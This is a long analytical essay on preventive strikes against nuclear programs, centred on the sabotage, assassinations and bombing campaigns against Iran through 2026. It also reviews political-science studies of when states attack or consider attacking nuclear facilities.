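Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most. Iraq's program recovered and Syria's did not, as we would expect if recovery depended mainly on a large scientific base, on access to other suppliers, or on humiliation by a public attack. Separating these explanations would require more cases, such as a secret program with many scientists or an inspected one with few. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) studies the effect of bombing on proliferation across more countries.

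Yadlin defends both raids but warns against treating them as a permanent doctrine, because Israel's enemies learned from them. His example is Iran, whose centrifuges are much harder targets than a reactor.

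## Sabotage and strikes against Iran's nuclear program

Destroying any single building would not end Iran's enrichment program. Iran's enemies have attacked the program since about 2009, first with malicious software, assassinations and explosives, and from June 2025 with bombers and missiles. This campaign is the best test so far of whether repeated attacks can stop a dispersed program. The attacks have had different effects on Iran's plants, its remaining uranium and expertise, and its leaders' interest in a bomb.

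### Stuxnet

In June 2010 a security firm in Belarus discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm written to damage the centrifuges at Natanz. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had developed it together, though neither government has admitted this. The plant's control computers were not connected to the internet, so the worm probably arrived on a USB stick.

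A centrifuge at Natanz normally spins about a thousand times a second. Stuxnet drove the machines well above that speed for short periods and at other times slowed them almost to a stop, straining the rotors until some failed. An earlier version closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the machines while showing operators a recording of normal readings.

David Albright's research institute in Washington estimated that the Stuxnet worm may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges then installed. IAEA inspectors counted about 4,900 centrifuges enriching uranium in mid-2009 and fewer than 3,800 in early 2010. By February 2011 the number enriching uranium had passed its mid-2009 level, and by the end of 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

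Obama administration officials told Sanger that the sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the evidence of any lasting effect was inconclusive, because Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the attacks. Iran's early centrifuges also broke often even without sabotage. The official estimate could still be right if Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster, which nobody can check.

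Diplomacy removed far more centrifuges than the worm did. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran took about two-thirds of its centrifuges out of service and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad in return for sanctions relief. Sabotage may have helped by giving negotiators time. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the following year.

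### The killing of scientists

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four men connected with nuclear research, three with bombs and one with a gun. Iran blamed Israel, which did not comment, and the United States, which denied involvement. Another scientist, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bomb in November 2010, and within months Iran's president put him in charge of the country's Atomic Energy Organization. In November 2020, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom the IAEA had linked to the organized weapons work that Iran halted in 2003.

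Robert Johnson wrote in 1964 that stopping China's nuclear program for more than a few years would probably mean killing its scientists. In Iran, killing scientists did not visibly slow enrichment, which thousands of people knew how to run. The killings may have done more harm to bomb design, which fewer people have experience with, but outsiders do not know how much design work Iran was doing.

The political effects are easier to trace. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20 percent and an end to the extra inspections Iran had accepted under the 2015 agreement. Iran did both early in 2021. Since February of that year, inspectors have not seen the workshops where Iran makes and tests centrifuges, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

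In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and within a week Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet. Its president described this as a response to the attack. Iran may also have wanted something to trade in the talks that had just opened in Vienna, so it might have done this without the attack. Iran's stockpile of 60 percent uranium, which later bombing failed to eliminate, began with that decision.

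### Twelve days in June 2025

By the spring of 2025 Iran was quickly adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Fortune (2025) reported the latest increase on May 31, by which time American and Iranian negotiators had held several rounds of talks without agreement. On June 12 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The same day, Iran told the agency about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors had never seen. The inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing that day.

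Israel attacked until June 24. It killed senior commanders and, according to one of its ambassadors, at least 14 nuclear scientists. Abbasi was among the dead. Israeli aircraft destroyed an above-ground enrichment plant at Natanz and the power supply for the larger plant underground. Israel had no bomb heavy enough to reach Fordow, the plant deep inside a mountain near Qom.

Early on June 22 in Iran (the evening of June 21 in Washington), American B-2 bombers dropped 14 GBU-57 bunker-busting bombs, each weighing more than 13 tonnes, on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran responded by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed.

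Israel had needed to destroy only one building in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007. Iran, by contrast, had declared 22 nuclear facilities to the IAEA, which later concluded that the attacks had affected an unfinished reactor near Arak and seven sites that held nuclear material. Iran said the attackers had also hit the new Isfahan plant. The other 13 facilities were unharmed, but most were laboratories, research reactors and power stations rather than parts of the enrichment program.

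### Months or years

Trump said the same night that the raid had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's enrichment sites. Within ten days, officials gave very different estimates of how long it had delayed Iran's nuclear program, including the Defense Intelligence Agency (the Pentagon's intelligence service), the CIA, Israel's atomic energy commission, a Pentagon spokesman, and IAEA head Rafael Grossi.

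| Who and when | Estimate | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked June 24 | A few months | Preliminary study, made about a day after the raid with low confidence |
| CIA director John Ratcliffe, June 25 | Key sites would take years to rebuild | New intelligence, partly from a source he called reliable |
| Israel's atomic energy commission, June 25 | "Many years," and longer if Iran could not get at its nuclear material | Unpublished |
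| Grossi, late June | A few groups of centrifuges running again within months | The agency's knowledge of the sites before the attack |
| Pentagon spokesman, July 2 | One to two years | Intelligence assessments within the department |

Most of these people had a stake in the answer. Trump's officials were defending his raid, Israel's commission was judging its own government's war, and Grossi wanted his inspectors back. None of them had sent anyone inside the damaged plants.

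Grossi was estimating how soon Iran could enrich some uranium, while Ratcliffe was estimating how long it would take to restore major plants. Iran could need only months for the first and years for the second.

Later events favor the longer estimates for the plants themselves. Iranian officials said Iran had stopped enriching uranium because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. No public evidence emerged in the eight months between the ceasefire and the next war that Iran had started again. In July 2026 there was still little movement at the three bombed sites, according to Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026). But Iran may have chosen not to rebuild where its enemies could easily strike again, and this evidence would not reveal a secret plant.

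### The uranium that survived

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when Israel attacked, most of it enriched to 5 percent or less. The dangerous part was the 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, and inspectors had measured nearly all of it.

Enriching uranium consists mostly of removing uranium-238. In natural uranium, each kilogram of uranium-235 comes with about 140 kilograms of uranium-238. At 60 percent less than 0.7 kilograms of uranium-238 remains, and at 90 percent, the usual weapons grade, about 0.1. By the standard formula for enrichment work, uranium at 60 percent has already had about 98 percent of the work it needs to reach 90 percent. (This assumes that the plant leaves 0.3 percent of uranium-235 in its waste.)

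The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for 10.6 bombs, which is where the often repeated figure of ten comes from.

Because so little enrichment work remains, a small plant could finish it. Iran typically connects up to 174 of its better centrifuges in a group called a cascade. If each machine does 5 units of enrichment work a year, a common outside estimate, one cascade could turn 60 percent uranium into enough weapons-grade material for a bomb in about eight weeks. Iran had around 20,000 centrifuges at its main sites before June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's June 2026 analysis, *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites*. A raid that destroyed 99 percent of them could therefore leave enough to produce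 material for a bomb, if the surviving machines were the better ones and Iran could still reach its uranium.

To make a weapon from weapons-grade uranium gas, engineers have to turn it into metal, shape it and build the device around it. Ratcliffe and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued in 2025 that destroying the conversion plant at Isfahan had left Iran unable to make the metal for years. This is one of the better arguments for the raid, although a few bombs need only tens of kilograms of metal, which a much smaller workshop might be able to produce.

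Nobody outside Iran has weighed or sampled the uranium since the attack, so the evidence that it survived is indirect. But early in 2026 the IAEA and Western governments believed most of it was intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. In March, Grossi said a significant amount was probably in a tunnel complex at Isfahan.

Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), published on August 7, gives an estimate by Albright's institute of where the rest is: 265 to 287 kilograms at Isfahan, up to 80 at Fordow, and the remainder at Natanz. On those figures, Natanz would hold at least 74 kilograms. About 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent contain enough uranium-235 for one bomb, so recovering the material from Natanz alone could provide enough for a bomb.

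Most of the uranium is stored as a gas in cylinders about the size of a scuba tank, which a few people could move without large equipment. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iran can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening, though they watch the site continuously. The day before the 2026 war began, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) described regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance. The agency could not tell from photographs what the vehicles were doing. Iran may have been moving uranium out, or reinforcing the tunnels against another attack.

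### How the inspectors lost access

IAEA inspectors were in Iran when the bombing started. The agency stopped its checks immediately and withdrew the last inspectors by the end of June 2025 for their safety. On July 2, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Inspectors regained slightly more access over the following months. They returned to the Bushehr power station in late August, and on September 9 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all the declared sites. Iran never put it into practice. UN sanctions came back into force on September 28. On November 20 the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for detailed reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran terminated the Cairo agreement that day.

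By late February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once, but into none of the bombed ones. In letters to the IAEA, Iran called normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under continuing threats of attack. Grossi replied that Iran could not make its legal obligations depend on the removal of those threats.

Iran had a practical reason to refuse as well as a legal one. A report on which tunnels were intact and where the uranium was would have helped anyone planning another raid. In November 2026 Iran complained to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and demanded that inspectors keep what they learned confidential. The offer also suggests that the United States lost valuable information when the inspections ended.

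After war broke out again in February, the IAEA could work only at the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel and is the least worrying of Iran's important sites. It inspected the station on June 1–3 and again on September 12–15. In June the agency called itself "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities," according to the Associated Press's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). Albright's Institute for Science and International Security (2026) described a "near-total" loss of monitoring.

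The agency's own guideline is to check such highly enriched material every month. By November 2026 it had missed 17 months in a row.

The bombing was only part of the reason inspectors lost sight of Iran's nuclear program. Iran had already restricted inspectors in 2021, and the IAEA's board found in June 2025 that it had been hiding things from them before that. But inspectors still visited Natanz and Fordow regularly and measured the uranium until the attack ended their visits, much as the raid on Osirak had pushed Iraq's program out of inspectors' sight.

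### War again in 2026

The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on February 17 and 26, 2026, with Grossi there to advise on inspections. Technical discussions were due to begin in Vienna the week of March 2, but the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28.

The war had wider aims than the raid of June 2025. Its opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials, and the attackers then hit command posts, air defenses, missile sites and airfields. CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026) describes destroying the nuclear program as a declared aim of the war. Ynet calls preventing an Iranian bomb one of Trump's central objectives.

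As far as the IAEA could see, relatively few of the strikes targeted nuclear sites. Satellite photographs showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, a structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor, and the heavy-water plant near Arak. The agency's next reports, in June, differed very little from those of late February, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Three months of war had not resolved the main uncertainties about the program, and the agency could not detect a covert change.

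By then the most important remaining target was the buried uranium. Bombs can collapse the tunnels above it, but removing or diluting it requires digging it up first. To do that, the attacker must either send soldiers or get Iran's consent.

In June the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding meant to end the war. Accounts of its nuclear terms differ. Al-Monitor reported that early that month negotiators were working on a preliminary deal that would have left nuclear issues for later. The Jerusalem Post wrote on June 23 that Iran had made the deal possible by agreeing to give up or dilute its uranium enriched to 60 percent. The newspaper expected the work to take weeks or months and to require special machines and protective suits. There is no public sign that the work has begun.

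The memorandum soon broke down. On July 20 Iran demanded that the IAEA condemn American strikes on the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to Naharnet's *Iran calls on IAEA to condemn strikes on under-construction nuclear site* (2026). If the report is accurate, the strikes did not reduce Iran's ability to make a bomb, because the plant was in early construction and held no nuclear material. The next day Trump threatened to bomb a site called Pickaxe Mountain. By August 17 a senior Iranian official was describing a shift to a "fully offensive" policy, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Threatens to Go On Offensive in Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

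### Building under mountains

A rebuilt program might be hardest to destroy at Pickaxe Mountain, a little over a mile from Natanz. Iran announced in 2020 that it would do nuclear-related work there, but it has never let inspectors in and says no such work is taking place now. The site's underground halls may be as much as 100 meters deep, beneath granite. Analysts doubt that even the GBU-57 bomb would destroy them, according to *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026).

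Analysts disagreed at first about whether the 2025 attacks had made Iran build faster. CSIS, a Washington research organization, compared photographs from June 30 and September 30, 2025, and found that Iran had stepped up construction, adding a security wall and extending tunnel entrances. *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, covered the same months and reported neither an expansion nor an acceleration. It also reported no sign that Iran could quickly rebuild what it had lost.

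*New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more construction at the site in 2026 than at any earlier time. Iran therefore built most intensively after the attacks, although it had started years before them.

Western intelligence agencies suspect that Iran is building an undeclared enrichment plant in the tunnels, according to CP24. Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026), citing CNN, reports that the United States is developing ways to strike the site. If Iran has moved centrifuges into the tunnels, it has lost less capacity than the state of the bombed plants suggests. The Jerusalem Post reports that few or no centrifuges remain at those plants, but that would be true whether the bombs destroyed the machines or Iran removed some of them. The IAEA cannot determine which happened, because it has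 had no count of Iran's centrifuges since it lost access to the workshops.

In November 2026, the agency also still did not know exactly where the new enrichment plant at Isfahan was or whether it held any uranium. The plant may be in the tunnels that the United States bombed.

The analysts' photographs that month showed another buried site, near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Natanz. Visible work on it began in December 2025, and by November 24 it had at least four tunnel entrances. Albright's institute says a nuclear purpose "cannot be ruled out." Sam Lair, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told Cook that it resembles Iranian missile bases. Without inspectors, a country at war that digs tunnels for its missiles will look much like one hiding centrifuges, and an attacker may bomb both.

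### Whether Iran wants a bomb

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not authorized one. When Israel attacked in June, its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran had begun taking new steps toward building one. Both could cite Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent. No other country without nuclear weapons was producing such material, and Iran had no convincing civilian need for it. But a government might also accumulate it for bargaining, or to be able to build a bomb quickly if it later decided to.

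The attacks gave Iran's leaders an obvious reason to build a nuclear weapon. They had stopped short of building one, and the United States and Israel had bombed Iran twice anyway. Ali Khamenei had also said repeatedly that Islam forbids nuclear weapons. His son Mojtaba has succeeded him, and outsiders have little basis for judging whether he agrees.

Iran also has reasons for caution. Israeli and American intelligence had penetrated the country deeply enough to find its leader, its generals and many of its scientists. An attempt to dig out the cylinders and enrich the uranium further might provoke another attack before it succeeded. Iran's leaders could therefore want a bomb more than they did in 2025 and still judge it too dangerous to try. An observer could not distinguish this from a lack of interest in a bomb.

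In November 2026, Iran told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not go ahead while Trump was threatening its nuclear sites, but affirmed its "firm commitment" to resume inspections once conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). This is some evidence that Iran had not decided to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it does not rule out a secret weapons program, because a government hiding one would have good reason to make the same commitment.

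### Time bought and inspections lost

Defenders can argue that the strikes kept Iran from producing more highly enriched uranium. According to the IAEA, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew by about 134 kilograms between early February and mid-May 2025, or around 41 kilograms a month, which is nearly enough for one bomb. At that rate, Iran would have added roughly 740 kilograms by early December 2026, enough for about 17 more bombs. The strikes seem to have prevented nearly all of that production.

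The strikes also destroyed an industry that Iran had spent about two decades building. The three enrichment plants that inspectors used to visit are in ruins or badly damaged, the conversion plant is out of action, and many experienced scientists are dead. Even if Iran has a hidden centrifuge cascade, it can no longer enrich uranium on the old scale. A larger arsenal would matter militarily, since a country with one or two bombs can hardly spare one for a test.

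However, the first few bombs matter most, and Iran already had enough uranium for those before the attacks began. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations told The New York Times that "the capability is largely still there," as Ynet reported. Her claim is reasonable for Iran's uranium and expertise but overstates what remains of its plants. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, argues that force could not permanently remove Iran's nuclear capability.

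The critics' other main argument is that the attackers can now see less of Iran's program. Before June 2025, an attempt to enrich the stock to weapons grade at a declared plant would probably have been detected within weeks. Now the United States and Israel depend on satellites and spies. Under Debs and Monteiro's model, we would expect more attacks in this situation, because a government that greatly fears a hidden program will act on weak evidence of one.

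The timing of the second war fits this expectation. It began eight months after the first ended, when no inspector could say whether Iran was rebuilding. Robert Johnson had warned in 1964 that four or five years after bombing China, the United States might have to decide whether to bomb it again, under worse conditions. With Iran, that decision came much sooner. The second attack led to a long war in which Iran struck its attackers, shipping, and Gulf states, including their [data centers](#). But the 2026 war had several purposes, so the surviving uranium cannot explain all of it.

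Defenders may reply that the war forced Iran to offer up the uranium in June 2026. This would be their best evidence if Iran had handed it over, but it had not done so by December. Critics can answer that the Geneva talks might have achieved the same without a war, though those talks had produced no agreement either, and nobody knows what the Vienna discussions would have added.

As of December 7, 2026, the two sides were still exchanging strikes, the United States was blockading Iran's ports, and talks had stalled, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had demanded in mid-November that Iran readmit the IAEA. Trump responded to the deadlock by threatening further attacks in 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's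 *Donald Trump threatens new Iran strikes in 2027 if nuclear talks fail*. On November 26 he said any new campaign would "definitely hit Pickaxe Mountain," although he had seen no real activity there recently.

Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, confirmed in Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) that no IAEA inspectors were in the country, and said that Iranian experts would rebuild the damaged sites. He has an interest in sounding confident. Inspectors could test part of his claim by counting centrifuges, but they could learn much more by weighing the cylinders at Isfahan, Fordow and Natanz. If all 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium were there, Iran would probably not have secretly begun using that stock to build a bomb. If 42 kilograms were missing, the attacks might have destroyed most of Iran's nuclear industry without preventing its first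 weapon.

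## Statistical studies of strikes made and considered

Iraq, Syria and Iran differ in so many ways that comparing their programs cannot show which differences led to the attacks. Political scientists have tried to find out by adding every other known case, along with the many pairs of countries that never came near a strike. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 to study when a state attacks, or seriously considers attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons.

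### What counts as serious consideration

Bombings are fairly easy to list, but considered strikes need a definition. The two political scientists count a government as having seriously considered an attack only if there is evidence of at least one of the following:

- A leader or cabinet-level official authorized the use of force, but no attack on the nuclear facilities took place.
- The government asked another country to help it attack a third country's facilities.
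- Leaders or cabinet-level officials argued for a strike in private, either within their own government or with foreign officials who were also considering one.

This rule excludes most staff planning documents. The study of options that General LeMay signed in 1963 would not qualify by itself, but the American approaches to Moscow about joint action against China would. The rule still includes some weak cases, because a government counts even if its only advocate of a strike was one hawkish minister with no chance of persuading the others.

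Studies of this kind usually treat each ordered pair of countries in each year as one observation, so Israel's conduct toward Iraq in 1981 is separate from Iraq's toward Israel that year. Researchers then look for what distinguishes the few observations with a strike or a serious proposal for one from the great majority with neither. Their main advantage over a list of attacks is that they include cases where nothing happened. Algeria, for example, may have wanted nuclear weapons and was one of the last countries to consider normal relations with Israel, yet Israel never bombed its nuclear plants. Fuhrmann attributes this partly to the fact that the two countries had not fought a major war against each other.

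The events are few. The cases up to 2000 in Fuhrmann's survey involve roughly fifteen pairs of potential attacker and target, and about half of those pairs led to an attack. Even this count depends on judgment calls, such as whether Israel considered bombing Pakistan or merely heard India's proposal.

### Violence, autocracy and opposed interests

According to Fuhrmann and Kreps, states attack or consider attacking a country's nuclear program when its bomb would seriously threaten them. The bomb seems more threatening if the two countries have fought before, if the country seeking it is highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies diverge.

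The reasoning behind the first factor is that a state with an old enemy fears the enemy will use the bomb to settle the dispute they have already fought over. Autocracy matters because a ruler who answers to no legislature or court may be harder to predict. Brent Scowcroft, the American national security adviser during the 1991 Gulf War, thought Saddam Hussein's "notoriously mercurial" behavior made an Iraqi bomb more dangerous.

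The estimate for earlier violence is the best documented. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. If this coefficient comes from a logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, earlier violence multiplies the odds of a strike or a serious proposal for one by about 17. Suppose two countries with no violent past had a 1 in 10,000 chance of either in a given year. An otherwise similar pair with a violent past would have a chance of about 17 in 10,000, or only about 3 percent over twenty years.

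The standard error is large, so on the same reading the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2.4 to about 124 times the odds. We can be fairly confident that earlier violence goes with more strikes, but we have little idea how many more.

In 2020 Fox and colleagues ran the original code on the original data and got the same result, a coefficient of 2.844962 with a standard error of 1.005768. FORRT records the outcome as "computationally reproducible, not checked." This makes a typing or calculation error unlikely, but it does not test whether the coders classified the cases correctly, or whether the result would hold with a different model or without the wartime attacks.

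The wartime attacks make the link between violence and strikes much harder to interpret, because countries already at war bomb each other's factories for many reasons. Iraq's raids on the Bushehr power station in the 1980s, for example, were part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry. Some of the link may therefore come from ordinary warfare rather than fear of a nuclear weapon.

The finding on autocracy has exceptions too. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona plant in 1967, and Pakistan considered attacking Indian nuclear installations in 1984, although Israel and India were both democracies. A few exceptions do not refute a claim about likelihood. Fuhrmann also points out that every strike carried out against a country without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy. But that record depends on the sample, which excludes Iraq's 1991 Scud missile attack on Dimona because Israel already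 had the bomb.

### Fear of retaliation and condemnation

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter states from attacking, and that concern about international condemnation did not appear to affect them either. The American files on China and Fearon's model suggest otherwise. Fuhrmann himself writes in his survey that American officials held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because they thought the military consequences would be too serious. He also quotes George W. Bush's memoir, in which Bush thought the air force could easily destroy the Syrian reactor but that an unannounced attack on a sovereign country "would create severe blowback."

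Considering a strike and carrying one out are different decisions, which may explain part of the disagreement between studies. If a test groups governments that attacked with those that considered an attack but dropped it for fear of war, that fear will seem to have had no effect, even though it prevented attacks. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) separate the two decisions. They write that countries are much more likely to consider attacking authoritarian states, but that a history of violent conflict is typically necessary for an actual attack.

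The crisis over North Korea shows why it matters whether a strike was made or only considered. It began when inspectors found irregularities at North Korean plants and the IAEA asked for special inspections. North Korea then announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea had considered raiding the nuclear complex at Yongbyon as early as 1991, and William Perry, the American defense secretary in 1994, later wrote that his government had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the program. All three of the threatening factors were present, and American officials considered a strike. But they expected it to have very serious consequences, and they accepted a deal in which North Korea stayed in the treaty in return for light-water reactors.

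India came closer to attacking Pakistan. Indira Gandhi sought a joint operation with Israel against the enrichment plant at Kahuta in 1982 and 1984, and her son Rajiv did so in 1986–87. Indira Gandhi approved a plan for a strike, but India called it off at the last minute. The two countries had already fought three wars, and a general ruled Pakistan, so the case fits the statistical pattern well. But a data set that records only whether India considered attacking would not show that it gave up the idea partly for fear of condemnation.

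In 1969 the Soviet Union seriously considered bombing China's nuclear facilities after the two countries' troops had fought on their border. This case also involved recent violence, an autocratic target and a bitter quarrel over policy. But China had tested its first bomb in 1964, so a study limited to targets without nuclear weapons would exclude it. Retaliation is most frightening when it could be nuclear, so a study that excludes such targets is less likely to find that the threat of retaliation deters strikes.

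The statistical results also call for caution because some estimates are imprecise. A factor estimated as imprecisely as earlier violence would have to change the odds about sevenfold to pass the usual 5 percent test, so fear of retaliation could have prevented half of all strikes and still been statistically insignificant. Researchers also cannot observe how much retaliation a government expected, so they use substitutes such as the target's military strength. The archives are better evidence on this question because they record officials giving retaliation as a reason not to attack. The statistics do support the weaker claim that some governments considered or made attacks despite substantial risks.

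### Whether attacks delay a bomb

After studying the causes of strikes, Kreps and Fuhrmann examined the effects of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 in *Attacking the Atom*. They conclude that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's program and that wartime attacks were less successful. In war, attackers often missed or did not know where the important plants were.

| Attack | Setting | Immediate result |
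| --- | --- | --- |
| British commandos on the Norwegian heavy-water plant, 1942 | War | Failed |
| Allied bombers on the same plant, November 1943 | War | Set production back by a few months |
| Iran on Osirak, 1980 | War | Minor damage |
| Israel on Osirak, 1981 | Peace | Destroyed the reactor |
| Iraq on Bushehr, from 1984 | War | Varying damage to an unfinished power station |
| United States on Iraq, 1991 | War | Heavy damage to some plants, while others escaped |
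| United States on Zaafaraniyah in Iraq, 1993 | After the Gulf War | Significantly curtailed one method of enrichment |
| Israel on al-Kibar in Syria, 2007 | Peace | Heavily damaged the reactor |

The evidence that strikes work better in peacetime than in war is weak, because Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two peacetime strikes up to 2012, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. Each was a carefully prepared attack by the same air force on a single reactor, so the better results may have come from having one essential target rather than from attacking in peacetime. The success of the Iraq raid, on the Osirak reactor, is also disputed, since a larger and more secret Iraqi program followed it.

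Attacks can also have indirect effects. Kreps and Fuhrmann found that a strike sometimes stigmatized a program and made foreign suppliers less willing to help, as when France declined to help Iraq after 1981. Losing foreign help would matter much less to a country that can make its own equipment.

Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the successful attacks came well before a bomb was imminent, when an attack is hardest to justify. This is much the same dilemma of timing that Yadlin described. A government that waits for better evidence gives its rival time to disperse its plants and train more scientists.

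### The beliefs of individual leaders

Two presidents who faced the same rival within a year of each other treated the option of force differently, which the rivalry's history of violence cannot explain. Rachel Whitlark, a political scientist, argues in *Nuclear Beliefs* (2017) that leaders take office with settled views about the spread of nuclear weapons. Pessimists expect new arsenals to bring accidents, war and further proliferation, while optimists expect the danger of nuclear war to make everyone more careful. In her theory, a leader ignores the military option only if he is an optimist and believes he can deter the country in question.

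Whitlark's main comparison is between Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson. In *Article Review 91*, a generally favorable review of her article, Volpe (2018) calls this comparison a good research design because it holds most other influences constant. Kennedy had worried about proliferation for years and thought a nuclear-armed Mao would be hard to deter. He asked for military options. Whitlark describes Johnson as a "weak optimist" who did not feel threatened enough to accept the consequences of an attack.

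Volpe doubts that the evidence on Johnson is so clear. Kennedy had already ordered the feasibility studies, so Johnson did not need to order his own. He may have looked at the options and decided that it was too late to stop a Chinese test. Johnson also later oversaw the creation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would be surprising if he were optimistic about the effects of nuclear proliferation.

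Which cases count as considered strikes depends on the definition. Whitlark counts a strike as considered only if the leader involved part of the national security apparatus and requested feasibility studies. By that standard, she finds that Johnson did not consider attacking China and George W. Bush did not consider attacking Syria. Both cases would seem to qualify under Fuhrmann and Kreps's rule. In September 1964 Johnson approved asking Moscow about joint preventive action, and in 2007 Vice President Cheney argued for bombing the Syrian reactor.

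Another problem is that few American officials have been optimists. Volpe notes that George H. W. Bush's administration ruled out force against North Korea even though it included well-known pessimists such as Cheney and Paul Wolfowitz. Officials feared that even discussing an attack would endanger their diplomacy. Whitlark later extended the argument in a book that, according to Georgia Tech, compares five presidents and several Israeli prime ministers. She makes a good case that leaders' beliefs affect how quickly they ask for military options. Her argument does less to explain why attacks are rare, because most of the pessimists did not attack either.

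### Strong states and weak rivals

Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, finds that the risk of war is greatest when a much stronger state faces a weak but rising rival, not when a rising state is about to catch up with the leading one, as is commonly feared. He argues that fighting a weak country is less damaging to the stronger state and that the result is more certain, which matters to leaders who dislike gambling. A smaller expected shift in power is therefore enough to make war worthwhile.

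Schub tested this on rivals whose balance was likely to change because one of them had a nuclear program. His earlier poster, *Unfair Fights*, reports 113 such cases and compares two of them. Egypt and Iraq were close to equal between 1976 and 2002, with Egypt at 0.44 on a scale of relative military capability. The United States was at 0.98 against Iraq between 1987 and 2000. Moving from the first balance to the second raises the estimated probability of preventive conflict from 16 percent to about 37 percent.

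These probabilities are far higher than any yearly chance of a raid on a reactor, partly because each case can cover many years. Schub also studies preventive conflict in general, so the 37 percent is not the chance that the United States would bomb a nuclear plant.

Schub acknowledges that nuclear programs do not start at random. A weak state may seek a bomb because a powerful enemy already threatens it, so the hostility could cause both the program and the attack. There could also be a bias in the opposite direction, because if the threat of attack deters weak states as Debs and Monteiro describe, some never start a program and will not appear in any data set of nuclear programs.

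Schub's result is indirect evidence that attackers take into account the losses they expect, contrary to the finding on retaliation. A weak target can do less damage in return, but it is also easier to defeat, and the statistics cannot fully separate these two effects. Schub thought his findings were encouraging for relations between the United States and China, since near-equals should need a very large shift in power before fighting made sense.

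### Rare events and missing deliberations

King and Zeng (2001), in *Explaining Rare Events in International Relations*, describe a problem with data on wars and coups, in which nonevents can outnumber events by thousands to one. Researchers who worry about having too few events often add huge numbers of observations, but then can measure only a few things about each, and measure them poorly. A study that paired 20 possible targets with 100 possible attackers over 60 years would have 120,000 observations, yet almost everything we could learn from it about strikes would still come from the same fifteen or so pairs. A new document that added or removed two or three of those pairs could change the results.

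Many deliberations are secret at first, so new documents about them continue to appear. *Preventive strikes on Nuclear facilities*, a 1995 master's thesis by Herbst, put the number of strikes considered since the Second World War at "perhaps ten." American deliberations are relatively easy to find, while Soviet or Chinese ones may stay hidden permanently. Historians are also more likely to look for attack plans between known enemies, which could exaggerate the importance of earlier violence.

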